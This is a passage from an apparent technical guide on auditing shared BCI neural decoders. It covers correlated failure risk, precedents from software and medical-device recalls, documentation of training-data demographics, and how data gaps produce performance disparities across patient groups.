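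No adapter can limit the effects of a change to the language model, because the language model runs after the encoder. Copies of a language model also tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model answering forecasting questions, ranging from 0.59 to 0.83 across the model families listed. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The 0.68 figure is closer to what an auditor might expect if many BCI patients tried to say the same sentence, such as a request for a particular medicine. It is not an estimate of r for BCI patients in general, because they say different things.

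Adapters do not protect patients from a server outage. Even a decoder that runs in the patient's home could stop working if it must connect to the server at startup.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Much of the theory about shared algorithms comes from research on hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe the 2021 paper's model, in which two firms take turns hiring one candidate each. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or a more accurate public one. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the public ranking whatever the other does, yet the two hires would be better on average if both firms used their own, because two independent rankings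 hold more information than one.

That particular loss depends on both firms hiring from the same pool, and BCI patients do not compete with one another in this way. The incentive problem still applies, however, because each patient may sensibly choose the decoder with the fewest errors, and anyone making these choices one at a time has little reason to consider the added chance of a mass failure.

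Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people whom algorithms judge. They call it outcome homogenisation when the same person gets a bad result from every system, such as a job applicant whom every company's software rejects. Their measure is

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

H is 1 if joint failures are as common as expected by chance, and higher if the systems tend to fail the same people. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained models on credit and census records for several prediction tasks, using either the same people's records or separate samples from the same dataset. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, but the models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, which an evaluation of accuracy alone would have missed.

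Outcome homogenisation is about many systems failing the same person, so H does not directly describe a shared decoder, a single system that may fail many people. H does apply directly to a patient with two systems, such as a speech decoder and a simpler fallback decoder to switch to when the first fails. If each fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, the patient loses both 0.04% of the time. If both were built from the same encoder and the patient lost both 1% of the time, H would be 25 and the fallback would be much less useful than it seemed.

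Bommasani and colleagues also tested models that start from the same pretrained weights, with less consistent results. For both images and text, fitting one layer on top of a frozen model produced more joint failures than fine-tuning all the weights. By analogy, a frozen encoder with thin patient adapters may produce more joint failures than full fine-tuning. The analogy is loose because the researchers fitted the layer at the output, while most patient adapters are at the input.

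The share of weights that models had in common was a poor predictor of how often they failed together. One method for text left 99.92% of the weights unchanged but produced about as many joint failures as full fine-tuning. For images, models trained from scratch had the most joint failures, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. The researchers suspect that these models had all learned the quirks of the same small dataset. An auditor should therefore measure how often decoders fail together rather than infer it from shared weights.

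Defenses of monoculture based on hiring offer little reassurance about a medical device. Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the dangers of monoculture. If 90 firms each hire a different one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. But while the number of jobs may be fixed, the number of working decoders is not, and all 200 can fail on the same morning.

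Another of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments fits BCIs better. They accept that several different algorithms can hold more information than a single one, but point out that a developer can keep this benefit by combining them into an ensemble. A BCI company could average the outputs of several separately trained encoders, which might compensate for some of the inputs that individual encoders handle badly. The ensemble would need more computing power to keep up with live speech, though, and a bad update could still reach all of it.

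### Precedents from other systems

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines, among other organisations.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule that required 21 inputs, when the code on customers' machines supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never read it. Four earlier updates with the same type of rule had caused no trouble. The 19 July update was the first that needed the 21st input, and the software crashed when it tried to read it.

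CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that this update skipped those stages because it counted as configuration data rather than code. A BCI developer could make the same distinction and test a new encoder for weeks while sending a revised word list to everyone overnight. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which spared machines that were offline at the time. Macs and Linux machines were also unaffected. But the number of Windows machines online took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

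In the same year, a faulty phone app put people with insulin pumps at risk. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* describes how the app could repeatedly crash and restart, increasing Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which could drain its battery and stop the insulin. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States. By mid-April the FDA had reports of 224 injuries, about one for every 380 devices, and no deaths. Every copy of the app had the same fault, but the harm depended on other things, perhaps including how soon a user noticed the low battery. Tandem's first fix did not work for everyone, and the company released another in August, more than six months after the faulty version.

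The fault in that case was outside the dosing software, so an auditor who looked only at the algorithm would have missed the risk. The sharing map for a BCI should include any phone app or accessory that can drain the implant's battery or interrupt its connection.

A repair can also spread problems, as happened with Boston Scientific's pacemakers. Some of the company's devices had an increased risk of permanently entering Safety Mode, a backup mode with limited functions that cannot regulate every patient's heart properly. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers* gives an idea of the scale. The FDA's recall database attributes the problem to a faulty material or component, so it began in the hardware. The company issued a software patch, but Australia's regulator, the TGA, warned that the patch had two unintended effects.

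A further update, which doctors had to install in person, was meant to correct problems from an earlier one, according to NTD's *FDA Issues Update on Recall of Heart Devices After 4 Deaths Reported* (2026). FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* states that Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries related to the issue by 18 March 2026. Those figures cover the whole problem and don't show how many cases, if any, came from the software.

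There appears to be no public record of a BCI decoder fault that affected several patients at once. Tu's review lists complications of surgery, wound problems, effects of electrical stimulation, changes in the devices and the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on, but no fault of this kind. The FDA's adverse-event reports may include incidents that nobody has written up.

The lack of recorded failures is weak evidence of safety, because few patients have yet used a decoder that could fail in this way. The closest known case, the lead problem that made Synchron pause enrolment, involves hardware.

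### When sharing reduces the risk

Sharing can also prevent failures. Pooling patients' data sometimes makes a decoder more accurate, especially for those who have provided little, and a more accurate decoder may become unusable less often.

Rare faults are also found sooner when many patients share a decoder. Suppose a bug occurs on average once in every 1,000 days of use. A single patient would wait nearly three years to encounter it, but a group of 200 patients on the same version would see it about every five days. If somebody recognises the bug the first time, the other 199 may never be affected. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove if every outcome depends on one algorithm. Early detection helps most with faults that appear at random. It can't protect other patients if an update breaks every decoder at the same moment.

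When patients share a decoder, one repair can reach all of them. If 200 patients each had a different decoder, engineers might have to find and fix the same mistake 200 times. In 2025 Tandem discovered that its Mobi insulin pumps could mistake normal readings from their vibration motor for a breakdown and stop delivering insulin. More than 17,700 devices had the fault, according to Fierce Biotech's *Tandem Diabetes issues software device correction for insulin pump malfunction*. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* reports four serious injuries and no deaths. Users could install the corrected software from a phone app, free of charge and without visiting a clinic.

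Whether these benefits outweigh the added risk depends largely on how long a common failure lasts. On average, patients lose fewer days with a shared decoder if

cD < (p₀ − p₁)d

The left side is the loss from common failures, where c is the chance of such a failure per release and D is the average number of days each patient then loses. On the right, p₀ is the chance that a separate decoder fails, p₁ is the chance that a shared decoder fails for one patient alone, and d is the number of days such a failure lasts.

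The earlier figures put p₀ at 2%, c at 0.5% and the loss from each individual failure at one day. If pooling halves individual failures to 1%, sharing loses fewer days overall as long as a common failure lasts less than two days on average. If pooling prevented every individual failure, the limit would be four days. If engineers restored ten patients a day by hand, the 200 patients would wait an average of 10.5 days, and no reduction in individual failures could make up for the common ones. If engineers could return everyone to the previous version within an hour, even a small reduction would be enough.

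A company could also divide its patients between two encoders. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) analyses a similar choice for farms using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each model's share of users. The index equals 1 if everyone uses one model and 0.5 if users split evenly between two. Suppose 200 patients are split evenly between two encoders that fail independently, each with a 0.5% chance per release. The chance that a release fails for all 200 patients falls from one in 200 to one in 40,000, but the chance that it fails for 100 of them is about one in 100.

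The split would achieve less if both encoders were pretrained on the same corpus or used the same language model, since their failures would then be correlated. The split can also leave some people with a less accurate model. In Belgaid's simulations of five Moroccan cereal systems, an even split between nine families of models reduced the total modelled loss, but for every crop, farms gave up more accuracy on average than Belgaid's limit allowed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so a BCI developer may be able to avoid this loss of accuracy by finding a second encoder that matches the first in accuracy but makes different mistakes.

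The inequality leaves out everyday decoding errors. Some patients might accept a small risk of losing the decoder for a week in return for fewer wrong words every day, and the developer should ask them. The inequality also weights every lost day equally. Harrell has slower methods to fall back on, but a patient with no other way to call for help could come to serious harm within hours. Even if the average loss is low, the developer should give that patient a backup that does not depend on any of the shared components.

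## Checking whose brain recordings trained the model

The sharing map has a column listing whose data trained each component. For a shared decoder, one cell may represent dozens of people from many earlier studies. The auditor therefore needs a second table, with a row for every source dataset in the pretraining corpus. It should show who contributed, how much data each person contributed and which kinds of patient are missing. The auditor can use this table to decide which groups to test, but not to determine whether the decoder works less well for the missing patients.

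### What to write down about each dataset

For each dataset, the auditor should record in a table the number of people, the hours of recordings from each, their sex, age, ethnicity, diagnosis, language and country, and the type and location of the electrodes. Each person should keep the same code across datasets, because participants in implant trials often appear in several papers and datasets.

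The auditor should ask for the implant's coordinates, because "motor cortex" is too vague an entry for the implant site. In *Single-neuron recordings zoom into 'blurry map' of human motor cortex*, López Lloreda (2026) explains that neurons across the motor cortex carry information about the whole body, although textbooks picture it as a map with a separate region for each body part. Electrodes a short distance apart may therefore pick up rather different mixtures of signals.

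The last column records which data are missing and why. An empty cell for ethnicity could mean that the researchers never asked, that they asked but withheld the answers to protect privacy, or that they were not allowed to ask. Morales, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of developmental EEG* that some countries restrict the collection of data on race and ethnicity, partly because of past genocides. The developer may still be able to get withheld answers from the researchers.

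Some datasets are well documented. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* describes recordings from 19 patients with epilepsy, all native speakers of Japanese. The researchers list each patient's age, sex, handedness, age when seizures began, and scores on tests of intelligence, memory and language. They also state that they had no exact electrode coordinates for one patient. A developer who pools this dataset with others could copy most of the auditor's row from the paper.

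Totals for each trait can hide gaps, so the auditor should also count people by combinations of traits. Suppose a training set combines recordings from ten paralysed implant users, two of them women, and ten epilepsy patients who can move normally, eight of them women. Half of the contributors are women, but only two of those women are paralysed, so a woman paralysed by ALS would share both traits with only two contributors.

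### Why hours mislead

Developers usually give the size of a corpus in hours. A thousand hours could come from a hundred people or from one, and a decoder that has seen only one brain has had no chance to learn how brains differ. A better summary is the effective number of contributors:

n_eff = 1 / Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is person i's share of the total hours, and the sum runs over everyone in the corpus. The sum is again the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, applied to people's hours instead of farms' models. If everyone contributes equally, n_eff is the number of people, and it falls toward 1 as one person's share comes to dominate.

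Suppose 11 people supply 1,000 hours of recordings, 500 from one person and 50 from each of the other ten. The squared shares are 0.25 for the first person and 0.0025 for each of the others, which add up to 0.275. The effective number of contributors, n_eff, is the reciprocal of that sum, about 3.6. Recruiting more people would hardly raise it if one person still supplied half of the data. With a hundred others at five hours each, n_eff would be only 3.96, and it would stay below 4 however many more joined.

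Daily home use can produce a much greater imbalance. Harrell has used his implant for about 3,800 hours. In October 2026, the company Precision Neuroscience published a brain atlas with a total of about 180 hours of recordings from 70 surgical patients. If the software had saved everything from Harrell's sessions and a developer pooled those recordings with the atlas data, the corpus would contain 71 people but have an n_eff of about 1.1.

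The auditor should calculate n_eff for each group of patients as well as for the whole corpus. If the person with 500 hours in the earlier example is the only woman, n_eff among women is 1, even though she supplies half of the hours and a developer could truthfully call the corpus balanced by sex.

Some developers reduce the imbalance during training by drawing on each person's recordings equally often. In that case, sᵢ should be the person's share of the examples the model actually trained on. Equal sampling raises n_eff, but repeating someone's two hours of recordings adds no new brain activity. n_eff also doesn't measure how varied the people are, so thirty men of the same age with the same diagnosis, implant and hours of recordings would have an n_eff of 30.

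### People with long-term implants

The most useful recordings would come from people who already have implants for paralysis or loss of speech. Three reviews have tried to count these people. *Outcome measures in implantable brain-computer interface research* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) matched participants across 77 studies and found 53 separate people. Its update, *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (Dohle, Swanson and colleagues, 2025), reached 80 by adding newer papers and 23 people known only from sources such as press releases, conference talks and emails from researchers. *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* (Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal) counted 67 people who received implants between 1998 and 2023.

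| | Dohle and colleagues, 2024 | Patrick-Krueger and colleagues | Dohle and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People identified | 53 | 67 | 80 |
| People in the demographic figures | 53 | 67 | 57 |
| Men | 41 (77%) | 49 (73%) | 45 (79%) |
| Spinal cord injury | 21 | 28 | 23 |
| ALS | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Stroke | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Other or unknown diagnosis | 8 | 10 | 8 |

All three groups have a large majority of men, but they overlap heavily, so these are not three independent findings. Spinal cord injury is much more common in men, which probably explains part of the imbalance. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues could not establish the sex of seven participants, so women made up between 16% and 27% of their group. Between the two reviews by Dohle and colleagues, the number of people in published studies rose by four, and the number of men also rose by four.

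The average age was about 45. That is fairly young for people with ALS or stroke, but less so for people with spinal cord injuries, many of whom are injured before 50.

Of the 67 people in Patrick-Krueger and colleagues' review, 51 were in the United States, ten in the European Union, four in Australia and two in Asia. Dohle and colleagues counted publications instead and found that American research groups had produced 83% of them. Publication shares are a poor guide to where patients live or what language they speak, because one participant can appear in many papers.

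These figures are dated, since the roughly 120 people with implants in China now outnumber the participants in any of the three reviews. Dohle and colleagues also excluded papers not in English, so an update using their method could miss many of the newer patients. The typical implant user may no longer be American, but most of the recordings available to an outside developer probably still come from Americans. A decoder pretrained on those recordings could then be given to patients whose language and diagnosis are rare in the training data.

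Much of the information an auditor wants is missing. The participant table in the 2024 review by Dohle and colleagues lists gender, age and diagnosis but not ethnicity or language, and it gives countries by study, not by person. The 2025 demographics leave out the 23 people from unpublished sources, more than a quarter of the total. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues had to rely on press releases and personal contacts to identify a quarter of their participants. They add that researchers rarely report signal quality over time or why someone left a trial.

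Privacy is one reason for these gaps. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues suspect that recent papers omit the date of surgery to keep participants from being identified. The 67 people in the review came from 21 research groups, about three per group on average, so a participant's age, diagnosis and hospital could be enough to identify them. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues recommend a registry of participants. An auditor could also ask to see the full table in confidence while the developer publishes only totals.

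A few trials supply much of the data. According to Hahn et al. (2025), BrainGate and its successor BrainGate2 enrolled 14 people between 2004 and 2019, equivalent to about a quarter of the 57 people with published data, and gave them 20 electrode arrays. Because these participants took part in so many experiments, readers can mistake them for several separate groups. The safety studies that Tu reviewed also share participants, and they differ in how they measure time with an implant.

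### Two people behind the public speech data

The choice is narrower still for speech, because the two main public datasets from electrodes in the cortex are T12's and Harrell's. T12 is a woman with ALS who can no longer speak intelligibly. Her dataset, *Data for: A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, includes sentences and experiments on movements of her face and mouth. Harrell's is *Data for: An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. Measuring each person's data in sentences, because the two spoke at different speeds, gives an n_eff of 2.0, the maximum for two people.

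A developer who pretrained on both datasets would have recordings from one woman and one man, and could report that half of the contributors were women. With only one person of each sex, nobody could tell whether a difference between her signals and Harrell's came from her sex, her age, the position of her electrodes or the course of her disease. Both participants have ALS and Utah arrays, and both were trying to speak English. Neither dataset includes anyone who lost speech through a stroke or anyone attempting Mandarin, in which the pitch of a syllable can change a word's meaning.

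A company may have recordings from many more people, but an outside auditor can examine those recordings only if the company agrees. If it won't give a breakdown by person, the auditor should record n_eff as unknown rather than estimate it from the total hours.

### Surgical patients who can speak and move

Most recordings from the surface of the brain come from people who do not need a BCI. When drugs fail to control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may temporarily place a grid of electrodes on the brain to find where the seizures start. Some patients agree to do tasks such as reading aloud or moving their fingers while the grid is in place, and some agree to an additional grid for research. These patients can usually speak and move normally, so a microphone or camera can capture exactly what they did. The audio or video makes the brain recordings easy to label, but no such record of speech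 exists for patients who cannot speak.

*Optimal Size of Electrocorticography Grids for Classification of Hand Movements* used recordings from nine people, all with epilepsy. *Temporal responses in sensorimotor cortex during hand movements* had a main group of eight able-bodied epilepsy patients aged 19 to 50, six of them women. It also included two people with impaired movement, a 63-year-old man who had lost his right hand and a 53-year-old woman with locked-in syndrome caused by ALS.

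If the woman's signals differed from those of the able-bodied group, the cause might be her disease or her age, since she was older than all of them. An auditor can't separate the two effects in a corpus with this structure. The woman should have her own row in the auditor's table, because an average over all ten people would hide the only one who resembles the intended user.

Epilepsy patients can differ from healthy speakers even when their speech is intact. In the Japanese study, the first four patients scored between 95.6 and 98.5 out of 100 on a test for language disorders, so they had little trouble speaking. But their verbal IQ scores ranged from 67 to 84, compared with a population average of 100. Several also had abnormal tissue or a cyst in the brain. The entry "epilepsy, speech intact" would be accurate but would omit these differences, which could affect the recordings.

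Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) describes the largest recent addition to this kind of data, recordings from 70 patients at 12 academic medical centres, made with thin films that carry up to 1,024 electrodes each. The 87,342 electrodes recorded from the regions for movement, touch, language and hearing, and from parts of the brainstem and spinal cord. The researchers used the recordings to decode arm movements in real time, and to infer speech and facial expressions. They also found that the areas for different fingers lay in a consistent order across patients.

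That order could help a developer line up electrodes from different brains, which shared decoders often do badly. The atlas also has five times as many contributors as BrainGate enrolled in its first 15 years. But 180 hours of recordings from 70 people average only about two and a half hours each, and having many electrodes doesn't increase the number of brains sampled. Recordings this short cannot capture the months of drift that a decoder must handle at home.

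All 70 were already having neurosurgery. Patients in studies of the device might need an operation to remove a tumour or blood clot, for example, according to WVU Medicine's *WVU Rockefeller Neuroscience Institute, Precision Neuroscience expand partnership*. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations* reports that patients at another site were having electrodes implanted deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. An auditor should ask Precision how many of the 70 had each condition, and whether any had lost the ability to speak or move. The company has since passed 100 procedures, so the auditor also needs to know which version of the dataset a developer used.

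### Scalp recordings and their missing demographics

EEG datasets include far more people than implant datasets. One of the biggest public collections, the Temple University Hospital EEG Corpus, contains clinical recordings made in Philadelphia. Iyad Obeid and Joseph Picone, who built it, described 10,874 patients in *The Temple University Hospital EEG Data Corpus* (2016). About 51% were female, and their ages ranged from under one year to over 90. The corpus is much more balanced by sex and age than any collection of implant recordings.

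The corpus is less suitable in other ways. Doctors ordered these tests for medical reasons, often because they suspected seizures, so few recordings show anyone trying to control a computer. The patients all came through one hospital system. The standard file format for EEG has fields for a patient's sex and date of birth, but none for ethnicity or first language. A developer could reasonably use the corpus to pretrain a decoder for scalp signals, but would be wrong to count its 10,874 patients as contributors who resemble someone with an implant and ALS.

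Research datasets often have even less information about the people in them. Morales and colleagues read 700 papers that reported EEG recordings from children, published in six journals between 2011 and 2023. Of these papers, 89% reported sex or gender, but only 28% reported race, 16% ethnicity and 32% any measure of income, education or social class. Fewer than half stated the country where the researchers recruited the children. In the studies that reported race, 78% of the children were White, but nobody knows whether that figure holds for the other studies.

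Few studies of adults report race or ethnicity either. Morales and colleagues cite a review of brain-imaging papers from 2019 in which 4% reported it, and none of the papers that used EEG did. A second review found that 17% of papers in the journal *Psychophysiology* from 2010 to 2020 reported it. Reporting rates for children's EEG varied between journals, and *Child Development* had a higher rate than most, so editors may be able to raise rates by asking for the information.

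EEG equipment can exclude people. Its electrodes must touch the scalp, which is harder through some hair types and hairstyles, including some common among Black people, than through thin, straight hair. If a team discards noisy recordings, the corpus may end up less diverse than the group the team recruited. The auditor should therefore ask how many people took part and how many of them had recordings that the developer kept.

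Herbert, Ramos Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring individual biases in BCI research and users*, found an unequal gender distribution among participants in BCI studies. They also reviewed research suggesting that some EEG signals differ between women and men, but say the effect on BCI performance still needs study. Which gender is overrepresented may vary between studies. Herbert and colleagues note that women volunteer more often for many kinds of health research, while the idea that technology is for men may keep some women away from BCI experiments. An auditor shouldn't assume that an EEG dataset comes mostly from men just because implant trials enroll mostly men.

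### Animal recordings

Monkey recordings can make a corpus look much larger than its human part. Monkeys supplied 73% of the hours in BIT's pretraining data. A developer could accurately describe NDT3's corpus as "more than 36 subjects" without revealing that only about six were human.

Animals should have their own rows, with the species, the number of animals and the hours from each. Ethnicity, language and most diagnoses do not apply to them, so the auditor should mark those cells "not applicable" to distinguish them from missing data. The auditor should also calculate n_eff for humans alone. Monkey recordings may improve a decoder, especially for movement, but laboratory monkeys usually perform trained movements with healthy limbs. Hundreds of extra hours from them therefore add no examples of a paralysed person attempting to move or of anyone trying to speak.

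### Consent, documentation and the law

People whose brain recordings are used to pretrain a model may never have expected that use. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines general-purpose models pretrained on brain data, a category that includes shared decoders. Developers train these models on public datasets from hospitals and research studies, some decades old, and on recordings from commercial devices. They often combine the two, although patients and customers gave their data under different rules and for different purposes.

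Hanley and colleagues group their concerns under privacy, consent, bias, benefit sharing and governance, and propose basic safeguards for each while the field develops. They also question whether ownership and copyright, which dominate disputes over text and images, are the right framework for brain data, and suggest stewardship, dignity and collective governance instead.

An auditor can turn these five headings into extra columns:

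- **Privacy:** whether someone could identify a contributor from the recordings and the details stored with them.
- **Consent:** what the contributor agreed to, and whether that covers a commercial decoder.
- **Bias:** which groups are missing or have very few contributors.
- **Benefit sharing:** what contributors or their communities receive if the product succeeds.
- **Governance:** who decides on new uses of the data and handles requests to withdraw.

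The consent column affects the others. Suppose a company has to remove a participant's recordings because that person agreed only to academic research. Deleting the files would not remove their influence on weights the company has already trained. If the participant was one of two women in the corpus, retraining without the recordings would also leave only one. It is much cheaper to find the consent problem before pretraining than after.

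The EU's AI Act will make part of this documentation a legal duty. Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs approval from an outside body. An implanted BCI with a neural-network decoder would almost certainly qualify as high-risk.

Article 10 requires the data used for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system is for and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The developer must document where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected. It must also look for biases that could harm people's health or safety or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps in the data. The corpus table would supply much of the evidence, particularly if it separates unknown values from zeros.

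The law sets no minimum number of women, older people or speakers of a given language. Whether data is "sufficiently representative" depends on the system's intended purpose, so a developer could meet the requirement partly by narrowing that purpose. A decoder trained on English speakers with ALS is easier to defend if the company offers it only to English speakers with ALS. Limiting the claim this way would be more honest than making a broad one, but it would leave everyone else without the device.

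Article 10 also allows developers to use ethnicity and other sensitive data to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough, provided that they limit access to it and delete it once they have finished. Developers therefore cannot cite privacy alone as a reason never to check for bias.

The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where Article 10 would no longer apply to them directly. A developer should check which amendments have become law before relying on either change. Implant trials can take years, so recordings collected now may well end up in a product that has to comply.

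## Tracing how gaps in the training data reach a patient

The gaps shown in a corpus table can harm patients in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. For example, more recordings from women would not help a woman whose name is missing from the language model's word list.

Direct evidence from implanted shared decoders is lacking. The speech results for BIT and BrainWhisperer come from at most two implant users, a woman and a man, and MAPA's developers tested it on two held-out participants. These samples are too small to compare groups of patients. Until a developer supplies such a comparison, an auditor should record the decoder's performance by group as unknown.

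The available evidence is indirect. It comes from brain scans, scalp recordings, heart recordings and muscle signals, and much of it concerns models that diagnose disease rather than decode what someone is trying to do.

### Sensors that record some people worse

Poor electrode contact through some hair types can harm an EEG user in two ways. It can keep people with similar hair out of the training corpus, and it also gives the decoder a noisier signal from that user in daily use.

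Developers have a good reason to discard noisy recordings. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-JEPA, a model pretrained on 1.55 million MRI brain scans. Adding 25,000 rejected scans back to a training set of about 465,000 made the model worse. Patients' movements had spoiled many of the rejected scans, so a filter like this could remove more scans from people with tremor than from others.

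Electrodes inside the skull avoid the problem of hair, but patients' equipment can still differ. In brain imaging, equipment has sometimes mattered more than demographics. Huang and colleagues compared Neuro-JEPA's accuracy for four diagnoses and found mostly small gaps by age, sex and race. The larger gaps were mainly between scanner manufacturers, on two of the three types of scan. Most of the pretraining data came from Siemens machines.

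The researchers attribute these gaps to the mix of data rather than to "systematic model failure". A patient scanned on a less common machine still gets a less reliable result. *A4-MR* (2026), which describes another brain MRI model, also identifies the scanner's manufacturer as the only consistent source of disparity.

Such a gap can have a mundane cause. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports worse performance on images from Fujifilm machines, probably because some original images carried a label marking them as processed. A developer could fix that without recruiting new patients.

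A BCI's equivalent of the scanner is its implant. A decoder pretrained mostly on Utah arrays might work less well with flexible threads or surface grids. The imaging studies are indirect evidence for this, since scanners and implants distort signals differently, but they give an auditor a reason to compare devices before comparing demographic groups. If most patients in one country have the same implant, a gap between devices could look like a gap between nationalities.

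### Brains that differ with disease, age and sex

Electrode position is only one reason two people's signals differ. Disease and injury can also change which cells are active and how strongly.

*Decoding hand and wrist movement intention from chronic stroke survivors with hemiparesis* shows how much an injury can affect decoding. The researchers used a sleeve of electrodes on the forearm to decode 12 hand, wrist and forearm movements. Among people who had had a stroke, decoding was more accurate for those who could still move better. This is only indirect evidence about brain implants, because the sleeve reads muscles. A brainstem stroke can paralyze the muscles but leave the motor cortex intact, so a cortical implant might work well even where the sleeve would not.

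Evidence on sex is mixed. Herbert and colleagues reviewed sex differences in EEG, including some during imagined movement, a common way to control a BCI. Some of these differences might come from the instructions participants receive. According to one study they cite, using only the masculine form for people in languages that mark gender can change the size of brain responses that some BCIs rely on. A developer could therefore introduce a difference between groups through the wording of the calibration prompts.

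*Assessing gender fairness in EEG-based machine learning detection of Parkinson's disease* (Kurbatskaya, Jaramillo-Jimenez and colleagues, 2023) reported early evidence of unequal performance in an EEG classifier. The study used recordings of 169 people, about half of them with Parkinson's, from four centres in Colombia, Finland and the United States. The classifier, a simple statistical model, was trained on 118 of these people and tested on the other 51. It was right for 80.5% of the men but only 63.7% of the women. It detected the disease in 88% of the men who had it and 46% of the women who had it.

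A shortage of women in the training data cannot explain this, because 61 of the 118 people were women. The disease may affect women's EEG differently, or in ways that are harder to detect. Kurbatskaya and colleagues looked for differences in specific signal features, but none remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

The gap is also uncertain. Women did worse at all four centres, but the test set had only 19 women, and two centres contributed three each. The 95% confidence intervals for the two sexes overlap slightly. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and its figures are weak evidence for the size of any gap in a modern BCI decoder.

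*Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) reports a similar result with newer methods and a different signal. The researchers balanced their voice recordings by sex and by disease, yet performance still differed between the sexes. This evidence is also indirect, but together the two studies are a good reason not to accept a balanced corpus as proof of equal performance.

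### What a model learns from a 90/10 mixture

Pretraining reduces the average error, so it mostly captures what Hanley and colleagues call "typical brain patterns". Whether this harms people with less typical brains depends on whether they need a different mapping from signals to intentions.

Suppose a very simple decoder multiplies the strength of one signal by a weight, w, to set the speed of a cursor. For group A, who supply 90% of the training examples, the right weight is a. For group B, who supply the other 10%, it is b. If the signal has a variance of 1 in both groups, the average squared error is

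L(w) = 0.9[(w − a)² + σ²_A] + 0.1[(w − b)² + σ²_B]

The two σ² terms are noise, the part of the intended speed that each group's signals do not reveal. No choice of w can reduce them. Training finds the weight with the lowest average error, which is

w* = 0.9a + 0.1b

If a is 1 and b is 2, w* is 1.1, so the cursor moves 10% too fast for group A and 45% too slowly for group B. The avoidable squared error is 0.01 for group A and 0.81 for group B, or 81 times as much. The average over everyone is only 0.09.

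If both groups need the same weight, w* equals that weight, and group B loses nothing by being a minority. It even benefits, because group A's examples help to estimate the weight more precisely. A gap could still exist if group B's signals were noisier, but more recordings from group B would not close it. Something like this may have happened with the Parkinson's classifier.

A developer could count each of group B's examples nine times so that the groups carry equal weight. This would move w to 1.5 and give both groups an avoidable error of 0.25. The gap would disappear, but group A would be much worse off and group B's cursor would still be 25% too slow.

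A more flexible model can do better by using one weight for group A and another for group B, if it has a separate adapter for each patient or can infer the patient's group from the signals. But it must still estimate group B's weight from a tenth of the data. With 900 examples from group A, 100 from group B and equal noise, the estimate for group B has nine times the variance of the estimate for group A. This difference can matter a great deal if group B consists of two people, though it hardly matters if both groups are large.

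*A4-MR* contains a result of this kind. The researchers trained the last stage of several models to estimate a person's age from a brain scan. Every model did worse when they trained that stage on one sex and tested it on the other. When they trained it on both sexes, the *A4-MR* model showed no significant difference between them. Women and men apparently needed somewhat different mappings, and one model could accommodate both. But that model had many examples of each sex, which a BCI developer usually won't have.

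Models sometimes perform worse for groups that make up a small share of the data. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, people in their twenties and thirties made up 7% and 9% of the dataset, and performance for them was about 5% lower. But the same models performed about 2% better for women than for men, even though the dataset had almost equal numbers of both. Young patients may also have different illnesses from older ones, so their small share of the data might not be the cause.

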